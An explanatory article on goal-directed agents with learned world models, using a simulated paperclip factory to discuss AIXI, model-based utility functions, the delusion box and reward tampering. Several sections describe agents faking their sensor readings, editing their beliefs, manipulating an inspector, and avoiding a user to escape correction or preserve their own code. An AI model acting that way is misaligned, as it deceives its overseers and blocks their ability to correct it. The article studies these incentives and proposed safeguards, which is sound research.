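# Agents that pursue goals through a learned world model: how a machine could count and make paperclips

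## An agent, its sensors, its model and a factory of paperclips

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system, such as a chess program or a warehouse robot, that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response. Theories of agents usually add a goal, expressed as a number that the agent tries to make as large as possible. The builder of a warehouse robot would like that number to depend on the warehouse itself, for example on how many boxes are on the right shelf. But the robot has only its camera images, its wheel readings and whatever it can work out from them. In one design, the robot learns a model of the warehouse, and the number is computed from the boxes in the model. Most of the difficulty is in learning the model and identifying which parts of it represent boxes.

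The standard example of a goal about the world is the number of paperclips in existence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, mentioned a machine devoted to making paperclips on the Extropians mailing list in March 2003. Later that year the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), described a superintelligence that turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom wanted an arbitrary goal, to show that a very intelligent machine need not have human motives. According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* page, paperclips were a good choice because nobody is likely to build such a machine and the goal stirs no emotions. Yudkowsky has since reinterpreted the story as one in which people aim an AI at some other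 goal and a seemingly arbitrary one forms inside it.

Either way, the story requires a machine that pursues paperclips themselves. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* entry defines it as an agent that picks the action it believes will lead to the most paperclips, counting each clip once for every second it lasts. Such a machine needs an internal quantity that goes up when paperclips are made, and it has to get that quantity from its sensors.

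### The loop of action and observation

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) uses the usual formal setup. At each time step t, the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation, each from a finite set. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the history. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses almost the same setup, except that the environment may also send a reward with the observation. The reward is a number that scores how well the agent is doing.

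The agent learns about the factory only from its history. If two factories would produce the same history, the agent cannot tell them apart, however different they are.

A utility function assigns a number to each way things might go, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Hibbard's utility function takes a history and returns a number between 0 and 1. For a paperclip maker, it is simpler to use the number of paperclips, so that ten are worth twice as much as five. Since actions have uncertain results, the agent compares them by expected utility. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results. A sure five paperclips then has the same expected utility as an even chance of ten or none.

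Over several steps the calculation alternates between choosing and averaging. Without the discount that Hibbard applies to later steps, it looks like this:

value(h) = utility(h) + the largest value(h, a) over all actions a

value(h, a) = the sum, over all observations o, of P(o | h, a) × value(h, a, o)

Here h is a history, and P(o | h, a) is the probability of observing o if the agent takes action a after h. The agent takes the maximum over actions because it chooses them, and averages over observations because it does not control them. The recursion stops at the last step the agent plans for. To score only the final number of paperclips, a designer sets the utility to zero at every step before the last.

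The agent gets the probabilities from its world model, which is whatever it uses to predict future states and observations from its actions.

### The factory

A small simulated factory with two rooms illustrates this with numbers. The agent's camera shows room A. Room B is out of view and holds a press that makes paperclips from wire. The press either works or is jammed throughout the simulation. Each stroke of a working press makes one paperclip with probability 0.9 and otherwise spoils the wire. A jammed press makes none. The agent can order strokes, and it has a microphone.

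At the start the agent gives even odds that the press works. Then the microphone picks up a hum. A working press produces a hum with probability 0.8. If the press has jammed, the probability of a hum is still 0.2, because other machinery hums now and then. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by the probability that it gave to the hum, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

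works: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

jammed: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

P(works | hum) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8

Ten strokes of a working press yield nine paperclips on average. The agent's belief that the press works is now 0.8, so the expected number of paperclips from ten strokes is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Before the hum, the expected number was 4.5, and silence would have lowered the belief to 0.2 and the expected number to 1.8. The 7.2 is a belief-weighted average of about nine paperclips if the press works and none if it has jammed, so exactly seven is an unlikely result.

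The condition of the press is a hidden state, a fact about the world that affects what happens next but that the sensors do not show. The agent's probabilities over the possible hidden states, here 0.8 and 0.2, make up its belief state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) works out the general case, using a robot lost in an office building as its motivating example. The update first adjusts the probabilities for what the last action may have done to the world, then reweights them by the observation, as with the hum. The press's condition does not change, so the agent in the factory needs only the reweighting.

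A corridor of four squares illustrates the full update. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west. A robot that tries to move past either end stays put. The robot starts with equal probability on each of the three plain squares. After it moves east once without seeing the goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move they are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot is now fairly confident that it is in the fourth square, even though that square looks the same as the first two. Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that a correctly computed belief state contains everything in the history that is relevant to the present state, so the agent can plan from the belief state and discard the history.

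They do not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, and the factory shows why they don't need to. Suppose the agent also has a hand tool that is certain to make four paperclips in the time the press takes for ten strokes. Without listening, the agent should use the press, which makes 4.5 on average. If it can listen first without losing any production, half the time it will hear a hum and use the press, for an expected 7.2 paperclips. The other half it will hear silence and use the hand tool, for 4. The average is 5.6, so listening raises the expected output by 1.1 paperclips, even though it makes none itself.

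Statisticians call something like the condition of the press a latent variable, which is a quantity in a model that the agent infers and never observes directly. The number of paperclips in room B is also a latent variable, and it is the one that the designer of a paperclip maker cares about.

### Where the model comes from

Somebody had to supply the 0.9, the 0.8 and the 0.2 used in the calculation, as well as the idea that the press has two conditions. Kaelbling and colleagues likewise assume that their planner starts with a complete and correct model of how the world works. That is reasonable for chess, where the designer knows the rules and can write both the model and the utility function in advance. Hibbard contrasts chess with the physical world, which a designer knows a good deal about but which is too complex and changeable to program. There the agent has to learn its model, and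 the designer can only describe what to look for in it. Hibbard holds that if the designer knows nothing about the environment, nobody can define a utility function over the model.

An agent that learns a model can discover a variable that its sensors do not measure. In Hibbard's worked example, the agent observes two true-or-false values at each step, and they mostly run through a fixed cycle of seven pairs. The pair (true, false) occurs twice in the cycle, followed once by (false, false) and once by (true, true). The next pair must therefore depend on something besides the current visible pair. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few for a cycle of seven, while three have eight. Hibbard argues that the shortest model to fit the observations has a third, unseen variable, and that an agent with enough data will very probably learn it. He writes r for the variable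 in the environment and r′ for the agent's version of it. The utility function refers to r′ because the agent can compute only with r′, even though the designer may care about r.

*General agents need world models* proves that, under certain conditions, any agent that comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. An algorithm can recover an approximation of that model from the agent's rule for choosing actions. The proof covers environments that the agent observes in full, so it does not extend to what happens in room B.

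### AIXI, a model made of every program

The most general account of a learned world model comes from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts without built-in concepts such as rooms or presses, and its hypotheses are computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce observations as output. Every such program remains a possible world as long as its output matches what the agent has observed so far.

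Shorter programs count for more. A program of length ℓ bits gets the starting weight 2^(−ℓ), so one extra bit halves the weight and ten extra bits cut it to about a thousandth. This is the Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in the 1960s. For a string x that an observer merely watches, *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives it as

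M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). The formula expresses Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as a calculation. Hutter's formula for AIXI extends it to an agent that acts, by [feeding the agent's actions into the programs](#) as input.

 

Suppose three programs fit the history so far, with lengths of 10, 12 and 12 bits. The shortest predicts a hum at the next step, and the other two predict silence. Their weights are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1, so the probability of a hum is 4/6, or two thirds.

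With the factory's camera and microphone as its sensors, AIXI would weigh very different programs. One simulates two rooms and a press. Another stores the whole recording so far, plays it back, and continues with silence. Both match the past, but the playback program must contain every frame, so its length grows with the recording. The simulation must store only what its rules leave to chance, such as when a hum occurred, so it grows more slowly and soon outweighs the playback program by an enormous factor.

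Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe this weighted mixture of programs as the world model that AIXI uses for planning. They call AIXI optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. The prior depends on the choice of programming language, because the language determines how long each program is. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI may never converge to optimal behaviour if the prior is badly chosen.

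AIXI is not computable, so no computer can run it, although some algorithms approximate it and improve with more computing power. AIXI considers only computable hypotheses, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents that are separate from their environment "dualistic" and compare them to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. The factory example makes the same simplification. Its agent sits outside the simulation, so no accident in room B can damage the agent's memory.

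A more basic problem for a paperclip maker is that AIXI in its original form maximises reward, which arrives through the same channel as the observations. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, likens this to pushing up bars on a screen without connecting them to any pattern in the environment. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward with a utility function over whole histories. They then have to deal with programs that stop producing output partway through the history they predict. If the designer interprets this as a chance that the agent dies, they have to decide how much utility to assign to a history that ends early.

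Even so, a history contains only actions and observations, and AIXI's programs do not represent paperclips in any readable form. The program that simulates the press is a string of bits. Some part of its working memory presumably tracks the contents of room B, but that part is unlabeled, and another program of similar weight may track them differently or not at all. Hibbard's more practical agent keeps only the program with the highest product of prior weight and probability of producing the history, so there is just one set of variables to search.

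### Three counts of the same paperclips

The factory is simulated, which is useful because the program stores the exact number of paperclips, and anyone with access to the program can check the agent's count against it. In a real factory, the best check is somebody else's count, which also depends on eyes or instruments.

The factory has three paperclip counts. The camera count is the number of paperclips visible in the image. The model count is the number the agent's model gives for the whole factory, averaged over its belief state. The simulator count is the true number. In each case below, room A starts empty, the agent has heard the hum, and it has ordered ten strokes.

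| What happened | Camera | Model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The press works; nine strokes succeeded | 0 | 7.2 | 9 |
| The press has jammed; the hum came from elsewhere | 0 | 7.2 | 0 |
| The press works, and a conveyor has brought all nine paperclips into room A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| The press works, and a photograph of 100 paperclips covers the lens | 100 | depends on the model | 9 |

In the conveyor case, the model count is nine only if the model includes the fact that the conveyor leaves nothing behind. The photograph is a crude delusion box, a device that lets an agent choose its own observations. An agent can base its utility on the camera count or the model count, but not on the simulator count, which it never sees. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* presents the same choice between the agent's observations and its estimate of the state of the world.

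When the agent can't see the press, the model count is the same for a working press and a jammed one if both happen to produce the same history. The agent has made no mistake in either case. An experimenter needs many runs to find out whether the agent's model is any good. Out of 1,000 factories, half of them with a jammed press, about 500 will produce a hum, and the press works in about 400 of those. Ten strokes in each of the 500 make about 3,600 paperclips, an average of 7.2 per factory. If the simulator's average were 5 instead, the model's probabilities would be wrong, but a single run would be very unlikely to show it.

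If an agent plans with the simulator itself, a designer who can read the simulator's code could write the utility function in one line, as the value of the variable that holds the number of paperclips. This works because a programmer created and named that variable. An agent that has to learn its own model starts from pixels and sound, and the latent variables it learns have no names. One of them may track the paperclips in room B, or several may do so jointly, but the designer has to write the utility function before any of them exist. Sending the simulator's count to the agent as a reward does not solve this problem, because the count becomes one more number in the agent's history. Outside a simulation there is no such variable to read, which leaves open what the word "paperclip" refers to.

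## Utility computed from observations or from a learned model

An observation-based utility function scores what the sensors report, such as the factory's camera count. A model-based utility function scores the state of the world as the agent's model represents it, such as the number of paperclips in the model. The two counts agree as long as the camera works and every paperclip is in view. They can differ greatly once the agent is able to interfere with the camera.

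### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied what happens when an agent can choose its own observations. They started from AIXI and split its environment into an inner environment, which is the ordinary world, and a delusion box, which sits between that world and the agent's sensors and can replace any observation. Each action consists of an instruction for the inner environment, such as an order for one stroke of the press, and a short program for the box. The program takes the true observation as input, and the agent receives the program's output. At first, the program passes every observation through unchanged, and the agent has to discover the box by exploring.

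Take an agent whose observations include a reward between 0 and 1, and whose utility is that reward. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and r the average reward it expects if a box exists and it doesn't use it. An agent that programs the box to report a reward of 1 gets that reward if the box exists. If there is no box, the worst it can get is 0, so

value of using the box ≥ P

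An agent that ignores the box gets r on average in worlds that contain one. In worlds without a box it cannot do better than the maximum reward of 1, so

value of not using the box ≤ P × r + (1 − P)

Using the box is certain to be better once P is greater than Pr + 1 − P, which rearranges to

P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent prefers the box once P exceeds two thirds. If it already earns 0.9, P must exceed about 0.91. But the threshold is below 1 whenever r is below 1, and if the box really exists, exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1. Both bounds understate the advantage of using the box, so an actual agent would probably switch at a lower P.

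The camera count is not capped at 1, which makes the temptation stronger. Suppose the agent's utility is the camera count, a conveyor carries finished paperclips into view, and the agent has heard the hum. Running the press has an expected utility of 7.2. The agent also suspects that a drawer holds a photograph of 100 paperclips, but it has time for only one plan. Looking for the photograph has an expected utility of 100 times the probability that it is there, so the agent will look for it if that probability is above 7.2%.

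Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Yes, to report the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
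| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with each step it takes to succeed. If three faked observations would count as success and succeeding without the box takes eight steps, the agent prefers the box once the probability that it works exceeds 2^(3−8), or about 3%. The knowledge-seeking agent would not choose the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. Their arguments for these results are less rigorous than proofs.

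They also considered what happens if the environment can overwrite the agent's program. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box gets full reward for as long as it remains the same agent, so the only remaining risk to its reward is being changed. In a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. Similarly, a camera-count agent that has taped up its photograph would have a reason to stop anyone from taking the picture down.

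One possible repair is a utility function that scores the agent's whole history, including its actions. It could give zero to any history in which the agent tapes something over the lens. Heinisch replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function of this kind. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) prove in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task. Their proof uses a function that rewards the agent only while it acts in exactly that way. As they point out, a designer who could write such a function might as well program the behaviour directly. A less strict function has to anticipate every trick, and Alex Mennen, who proposed a different repair for AIXI, expected an agent to exploit any flaw in its instructions.

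### Choosing a model, then scoring its hidden states

Hibbard arrived at his alternative by thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He was evaluating his mental model of them, which he had built from observations. Watching a film changes his observations, but he updates his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the dogs.

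His formal version has two steps. The agent first picks the single program that best explains its history h:

model = the program q with the largest P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q)

P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions. Hibbard's example is a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that treats 0 and 1 as equally likely gives them 0.125. If the even-odds program is ten bits shorter, it starts with about a thousand times the weight and is still far more probable after three observations. But if four fifths of the observations are 1, the longer program gains about 0.28 bits per observation on average and becomes the more probable of the two after about 36 observations.

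The agent then averages utility over the hidden states of the chosen model:

utility(h) = the sum, over all hidden histories z, of P(z | h, q) × utility(h, z)

A hidden history z is one possible sequence of values for the model's unobserved variables. In the factory, z includes the condition of the press and the number of strokes that succeeded. After the hum and ten strokes, the average number of paperclips over these histories is again 7.2.

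The result is still a number computed from the history, so it fits into the planning recursion without changes to the recursion. Everitt and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that a belief state contains no information beyond the history, so a function of the history could reward the same tasks. With the model, the designer doesn't have to list the forbidden tricks, because the model already has to predict what a covered camera will show.

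Suppose the agent, having heard the hum, can either tape the photograph over the lens or order ten strokes.

| Plan | Camera count | Model count |
|---|---|---|
| Tape up the photograph of 100 paperclips | 100 | 0 |
| Order ten strokes of the press | 0 | 7.2 |

An agent that maximises the camera count tapes the photograph over the lens, while one that maximises the model count runs the press. The photograph doesn't raise the model count because the agent knows that it put the photograph there. The camera would now show 100 paperclips whether the factory held none or a million, so its image is not evidence of how many there are. Model-based utility removes the agent's motive to deceive itself, but its count might well be wrong if somebody else covered the lens without its knowledge.

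Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the difference into two short formulas. For a single action a, with s for the resulting state and r for the reward that the sensor reports, they define

value for a reward agent = the sum of P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r over all s and r

value for a utility agent = the sum of P(s | a) × u(s) over all s

The reported reward does not appear in the second formula, so the agent gains nothing from faking it. Everitt and Hutter compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment in which a person can plug into a machine that supplies pleasant delusions. Unlike a reward agent, a utility agent would not plug in. But somebody has to write u in terms of the agent's internal states, which is hard if those states are the activations of a neural network.

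### An agent with a switch for its own sensors

Hibbard tested the idea on the environment with the seven-step cycle, in which the agent learns that there must be a third, unseen variable. The three true-or-false variables are s, r and v, and the agent normally sees s and v. At each step they change as follows:

new s = true if exactly one of the old r and v is true, otherwise false

new r = old s

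new v = old r

The rule for s holds with probability α = 0.99. Otherwise s takes the opposite value, which puts the cycle out of step. The agent has a delusion box, a switch that replaces both of its readings with values it chooses. At every step it also announces "true" or "false", and it gets a utility of 1 if the announcement matches r′, the unseen variable in its model, and 0 if not.

If the agent gives r′ a probability of 0.7 of being true, it should announce "true", for an expected utility of 0.7. In general, its expected utility is the larger of the probabilities that r′ is true and that r′ is false. This ranges from 0.5, when the agent has no idea, to 1, when it is certain. The agent therefore does best by learning r′ as precisely as possible, whichever value r′ has.

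With the sensors working, the agent can announce r correctly every time, because the current r is the previous s, which it has just seen. If it turns the switch on, then according to its model the readings are its own inventions and contain no information about s. It has to extrapolate from the last real reading and can no longer see when s takes the unlikely value. Calculated from the rules, the chance of a correct announcement falls to 0.96 after seven unseen updates of s, 0.72 after seventy and 0.51 after 350. Hibbard proves that the agent leaves the switch off.

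In his second example, the utility depends on a variable that the agent can observe directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. With an accurate sensor, the agent can predict it with certainty on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875. With the switch on and the reading faked, the average falls to 0.5. The agent's model represents the sensor reading separately from the variable the sensor normally reads, and the utility function refers to that variable. Faking the reading therefore affects the score only by depriving the agent of information it needs to predict the variable.

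Hibbard acknowledges that his argument has limits. He gives two examples and a general reason to expect similar results, but no theorem for a broad class of agents. He also assumes that some algorithm can match a description, such as "the variable that is not observed", to the right part of the learned model. The argument depends on the world being somewhat unpredictable. If α were exactly 1, an agent that had learned the rules could predict r forever without further observations, so it would neither gain nor lose by turning the switch on.

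In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard added that the model has to be accurate, because mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer is a more urgent problem than self-delusion.

### What an honest sensor is worth

In both of Hibbard's examples, the agent has to guess something at every step, so it always has a use for its sensors. A paperclip maker needs its sensors only when it has a decision to make, such as when it listened for a hum before choosing between the press and the hand tool.

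Replace the hand tool with a spare press that is certain to make six paperclips in the same time. The agent can run only one of the two presses, and after the hum the main press is the better choice, at 7.2. Now suppose that the agent can first open the main press and look for a jam, without losing any production. With probability 0.8 it finds no jam and makes nine paperclips on average. With probability 0.2 it finds a jam and switches to the spare press:

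0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4

Looking is worth 8.4 − 7.2 = 1.2 paperclips, so the agent should look unless doing so reduces production by more than that. A less reliable check is worth less. Suppose the agent can only listen for a second hum, independent of the first and with the same probabilities. It should stay with the main press if it hears one and switch if it doesn't. The expected output is then 7.68 paperclips, so listening again is worth 0.48.

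Looking does not by itself raise the model count. Before opening the press, the agent gives an 80% chance to a count of nine and a 20% chance to a count of zero, which again averages 7.2. The whole gain comes from being able to switch. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly cannot expect to raise its own estimate just by choosing what to observe. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a fridge, where deciding to look inside should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, though seeing the milk should.

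Everitt and Hutter turned this principle into a safeguard for agents that learn their utility function from rewards. For each state, the agent predicts what reward its sensor will report and, from its current beliefs about the utility function, what reward an accurate sensor would report. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that the action might lead to. Taping over the reward sensor fails this test, because the agent is sure that the taped sensor will report the maximum reward but much less sure that an accurate sensor would. Under this rule, the value of an action reduces to the expected utility of the resulting state. They leave open how to build an agent whose two predictions reliably agree when nothing is wrong.

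Once a model-based agent has ordered its last stroke, nothing it could see would change what it does, so its camera is no longer useful to it. If covering the lens then freed enough power for one more stroke of the main press, worth 0.72 paperclips after the hum, the agent would cover the lens. It values accurate sensors only for the paperclips they help it make, so a designer who wants to keep watching through the camera needs some other way to protect it.

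### Keeping every program instead of the best one

Choosing a single program has a drawback that does not appear in Hibbard's examples. In the factory, the condition of the press is a hidden state inside one program. Suppose instead that the agent has two programs of equal length, one in which the press works and one in which it is jammed. After the hum, the program with the working press is four times as probable, so the agent adopts it and discards the other. It then expects nine paperclips from the main press and sees no reason to open it. It makes 7.2 paperclips on average, when it could have made 8.4.

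Hibbard avoids this by giving the agent a separate training utility function that rewards learning, then switching it to its mature utility function once its predictions are good enough. The agent can return to training occasionally. AIXI doesn't need a separate phase for learning because it keeps every program that fits the history. As Genewein and colleagues explain, actions that are likely to reduce its uncertainty tend to lead to higher rewards later, so AIXI already values exploration.

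Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, kept the mixture of programs and changed what the agent scores. Standard AIXI adds up the rewards in the observations that each program produces. Mennen's version looks at the program itself:

value of a plan = the sum, over all programs q that fit the history, of 2^(−length of q) × U(q, the agent's actions in q)

A program and a sequence of actions determine everything that happens in that possible world, including what no sensor detects. U can therefore run the program and count the paperclips in room B. Taping a photograph over the lens changes the program's output but not the count. However, U has to recognise paperclips inside any program, and it is very difficult to write such a function in advance.

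Any such agent can lack a best plan if there is no limit on its lifetime. Mennen gives an example in which the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step n is worth 1 − 1/n. Waiting one more step is always slightly better, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter use almost the same example, and prove that a best plan exists if the utility function is continuous. Continuity means roughly that two histories have nearly the same utility if they are identical for long enough.

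Mennen also assumes that utility is bounded above and below, because otherwise the sum over programs may not converge. An unlimited count of paperclips breaks that assumption. The factory avoids both problems by stopping after ten strokes, but a longer-lived paperclip maker would need to cap the count or discount later paperclips.

### Would the agent rewrite its own goal?

An agent that has no reason to fake its observations might still have a reason to change the function that scores them. Suppose the agent in the factory finds a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 100. After it runs the command, all plans score the same, so it might do nothing.

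Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the outcome depends on how the agent evaluates the future. They call an agent hedonistic if it scores future events with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores them with its present function and assumes that it will carry on with its present plan, whatever it does to itself. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but it takes into account that a changed agent will act differently. With the main press as the only source of paperclips, they value the command as follows:

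| Agent | Leave the function alone | Replace it with the constant 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7.2 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 7.2 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent issues the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command and may issue it by accident. The realistic agent does not issue it, because it predicts that the factory would sit idle.

Hibbard's agent is realistic in this sense, and he had already proved a version of the result. The agent uses its present utility function to choose its next action and its next decision rule together. Its present rule always picks the best available choice, so no other rule can be a strict improvement. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement and that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program.

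Everitt, Filan and colleagues removed the condition about strict improvement. In their theorem, a realistic agent may break ties in any way, and every rule it adopts will still do as well by the original utility function in the situations that actually arise. They assume that the agent understands what its self-modifications would do. The theorem does not rule out the agent interfering with its observations, so it complements the delusion box argument but cannot replace it.

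A realistic agent's refusal to change is a drawback when the designer has made a mistake. If the function counts staples as paperclips, the agent will resist correction, because a corrected agent would make fewer staples. In their 2019 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks, and the agent receives the right one if it walks past the user. An agent that plans for the effects of this change avoids the user and collects rocks. If the agent instead plans as if its present function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected along the way and collects diamonds.

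This second agent is close to the one that the 2016 paper calls ignorant. It doesn't foresee the effects of changing its utility function, so it may damage the function by accident, but the user can also correct it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. For a first attempt at defining a paperclip, letting the user change the function seems more important.

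An agent can also leave its utility function intact and change what the function refers to. Suppose the designer defines a paperclip as anything that the factory's inspector would accept as one. Persuading the inspector to accept bent wire then really does increase the number of paperclips, without any false sensor readings. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) considers the general case, in which people's values define the utility and the agent can alter the people. Hibbard proposed scoring the same events twice, once with the values people held before an action and once with the values they hold afterwards. If the inspector would have accepted six of ten objects before a conversation with the agent and accepts all ten after it, the difference of four is due to the change in the inspector. In the strictest version, the agent gives zero value to any past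 action that produces such an increase. Hibbard doubted that this could be proved to prevent similar actions in future, and suggested aiming for high statistical confidence instead.

### Tampering with beliefs

Another shortcut for a model-based agent is to edit its own belief state. Its memory holds a probability of 0.8 that the press works. If it could overwrite that number with 1, its model count for ten strokes would rise from 7.2 to 9, and further edits could make it believe there are a million paperclips.

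Whether this appeals to the agent depends on which model it uses to score plans. If the agent rates a plan by the count that its future self will report, editing the belief is worth nine paperclips or more, and the delusion box now acts on the memory instead of the camera. If it uses its present model to predict how many paperclips there will be, editing the belief does nothing for the press and is still worth 7.2. Editing can even do harm when the spare press is available, because an agent that has made itself certain will not check for a jam and so loses the 1.2 paperclips that the check was worth. In Hibbard's examples, the agent scores its possible futures with the model that it has already learned, which is the safe method.

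The agent cannot use its current model's predictions to identify a better model. Hibbard therefore proposes that the agent judge a model by how well that model explains the history so far. Updating the model is then a fixed part of how the agent works, so the agent never weighs it against its other plans.

Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, found that a model update can make the utility function give wrong values even when nobody has tampered with the update. Suppose the function treats the first number in the belief state (0.8, 0.2) as the probability that the press works. After more training, the model might store the same belief as (0.2, 0.8). The factory and the agent's confidence haven't changed, but the function now gives 1.8 paperclips instead of 7.2, and it would rate a jammed press above a working one.

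An agent that foresees this may try to keep its model from changing, which would interfere with learning. An agent that plans as if its present model will remain in use has no such incentive, provided the utility function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The utility function also has to interpret the belief state correctly. Otherwise the agent may look for belief states that the function misinterprets, which would give it another way to get a high score without making paperclips.

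The model must also keep track of the paperclips. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. Everitt and colleagues argue that training a model to predict observations still rewards tracking where the real diamonds are, because the agent can clear its view later and see them again. Training would likewise reward tracking the paperclips in room B as long as a conveyor might one day bring them in front of the camera. If nothing the agent could ever observe depended on how many paperclips were in room B, training the model only to predict observations would not reward representing them, and a utility function computed from the model could not count them.

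## Planning with a learned neural model

Hibbard's agent had to learn only three true-or-false variables. Many planners today start from video, and their world models are neural networks that can describe a single camera image with hundreds of thousands of unlabeled numbers. Most of these planners still work in four steps. They encode the observations into a state, predict the next state for each action under consideration, score the predicted states, and choose an action. Designers build their goal into the scoring step, and they have done this in several ways.

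### From a camera image to an action

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) introduced the robot planner V-JEPA 2-AC, which illustrates the steps. Its encoder, a network trained on a large collection of videos, divides a camera image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and describes each patch with 1,408 numbers. The state consists of all these numbers, about 360,000 in total.

A second network, the predictor, takes the state, the position of the robot's hand and a proposed movement, and outputs a prediction of the next state. The developers trained it on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, without telling it what the arm was supposed to do or whether it succeeded. They compared each prediction with the encoder's description of the image that actually came next:

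error = the sum of |predicted number − actual number| over all the numbers in the state

This is the L1 distance between the two states. To look further ahead, the planner feeds the predicted state back into the predictor together with another movement. Small errors accumulate, so distant predictions are less reliable.

The planner uses the cross-entropy method to search for a good movement. It draws a batch of random candidates, scores the predicted result of each, and draws the next batch near the ones that scored best. V-JEPA 2-AC tries 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, which takes 16 seconds in total. The robot then makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

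This predictor outputs a single future for each movement, without probabilities. Suppose a similar predictor had to output the number of paperclips after a hum and ten strokes of the press. The median, nine, has the smallest average L1 error, but the agent needs the mean, 7.2, to compare its plans. A planner that used nine would place no value on checking for a jam, just like the agent that kept only its most probable program. Some other world models avoid this problem by outputting probabilities or random samples.

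### A learned reward predictor

Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses a learned reward predictor as its score. The agents are best known for finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft. A player has to gather wood and make a series of better tools before mining a diamond, and the whole process takes experienced people about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented the first algorithm to learn to find diamonds from scratch, without human data. Every agent the developers trained found them within 100 million steps of play.

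*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned without playing the game. Its world model first learned to predict video from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. A small network called the reward head then learned to predict, from the model's internal state, whether the player had completed a task such as obtaining a diamond. The labels came from events logged in the recordings. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model, with the reward head scoring each generated future. This produced a policy, a rule for choosing actions, so the agent didn't need to search for a plan during the game.

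Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour games. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that started from a general vision-language model and imitated the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

While Dreamer 4 practises, its score depends only on the model's state. But the reward head learned to give that score from events the simulator logged, so the score ultimately depends on the simulator's records. A designer could train a similar reward head for the simulated factory on the simulator's paperclip count. In a real factory, people or instruments would have to supply the labels. If a photograph had fooled them in some of the recordings, the reward head would learn to score photographs highly. If no recording contained a photograph, the training would not determine how the reward head scores one.

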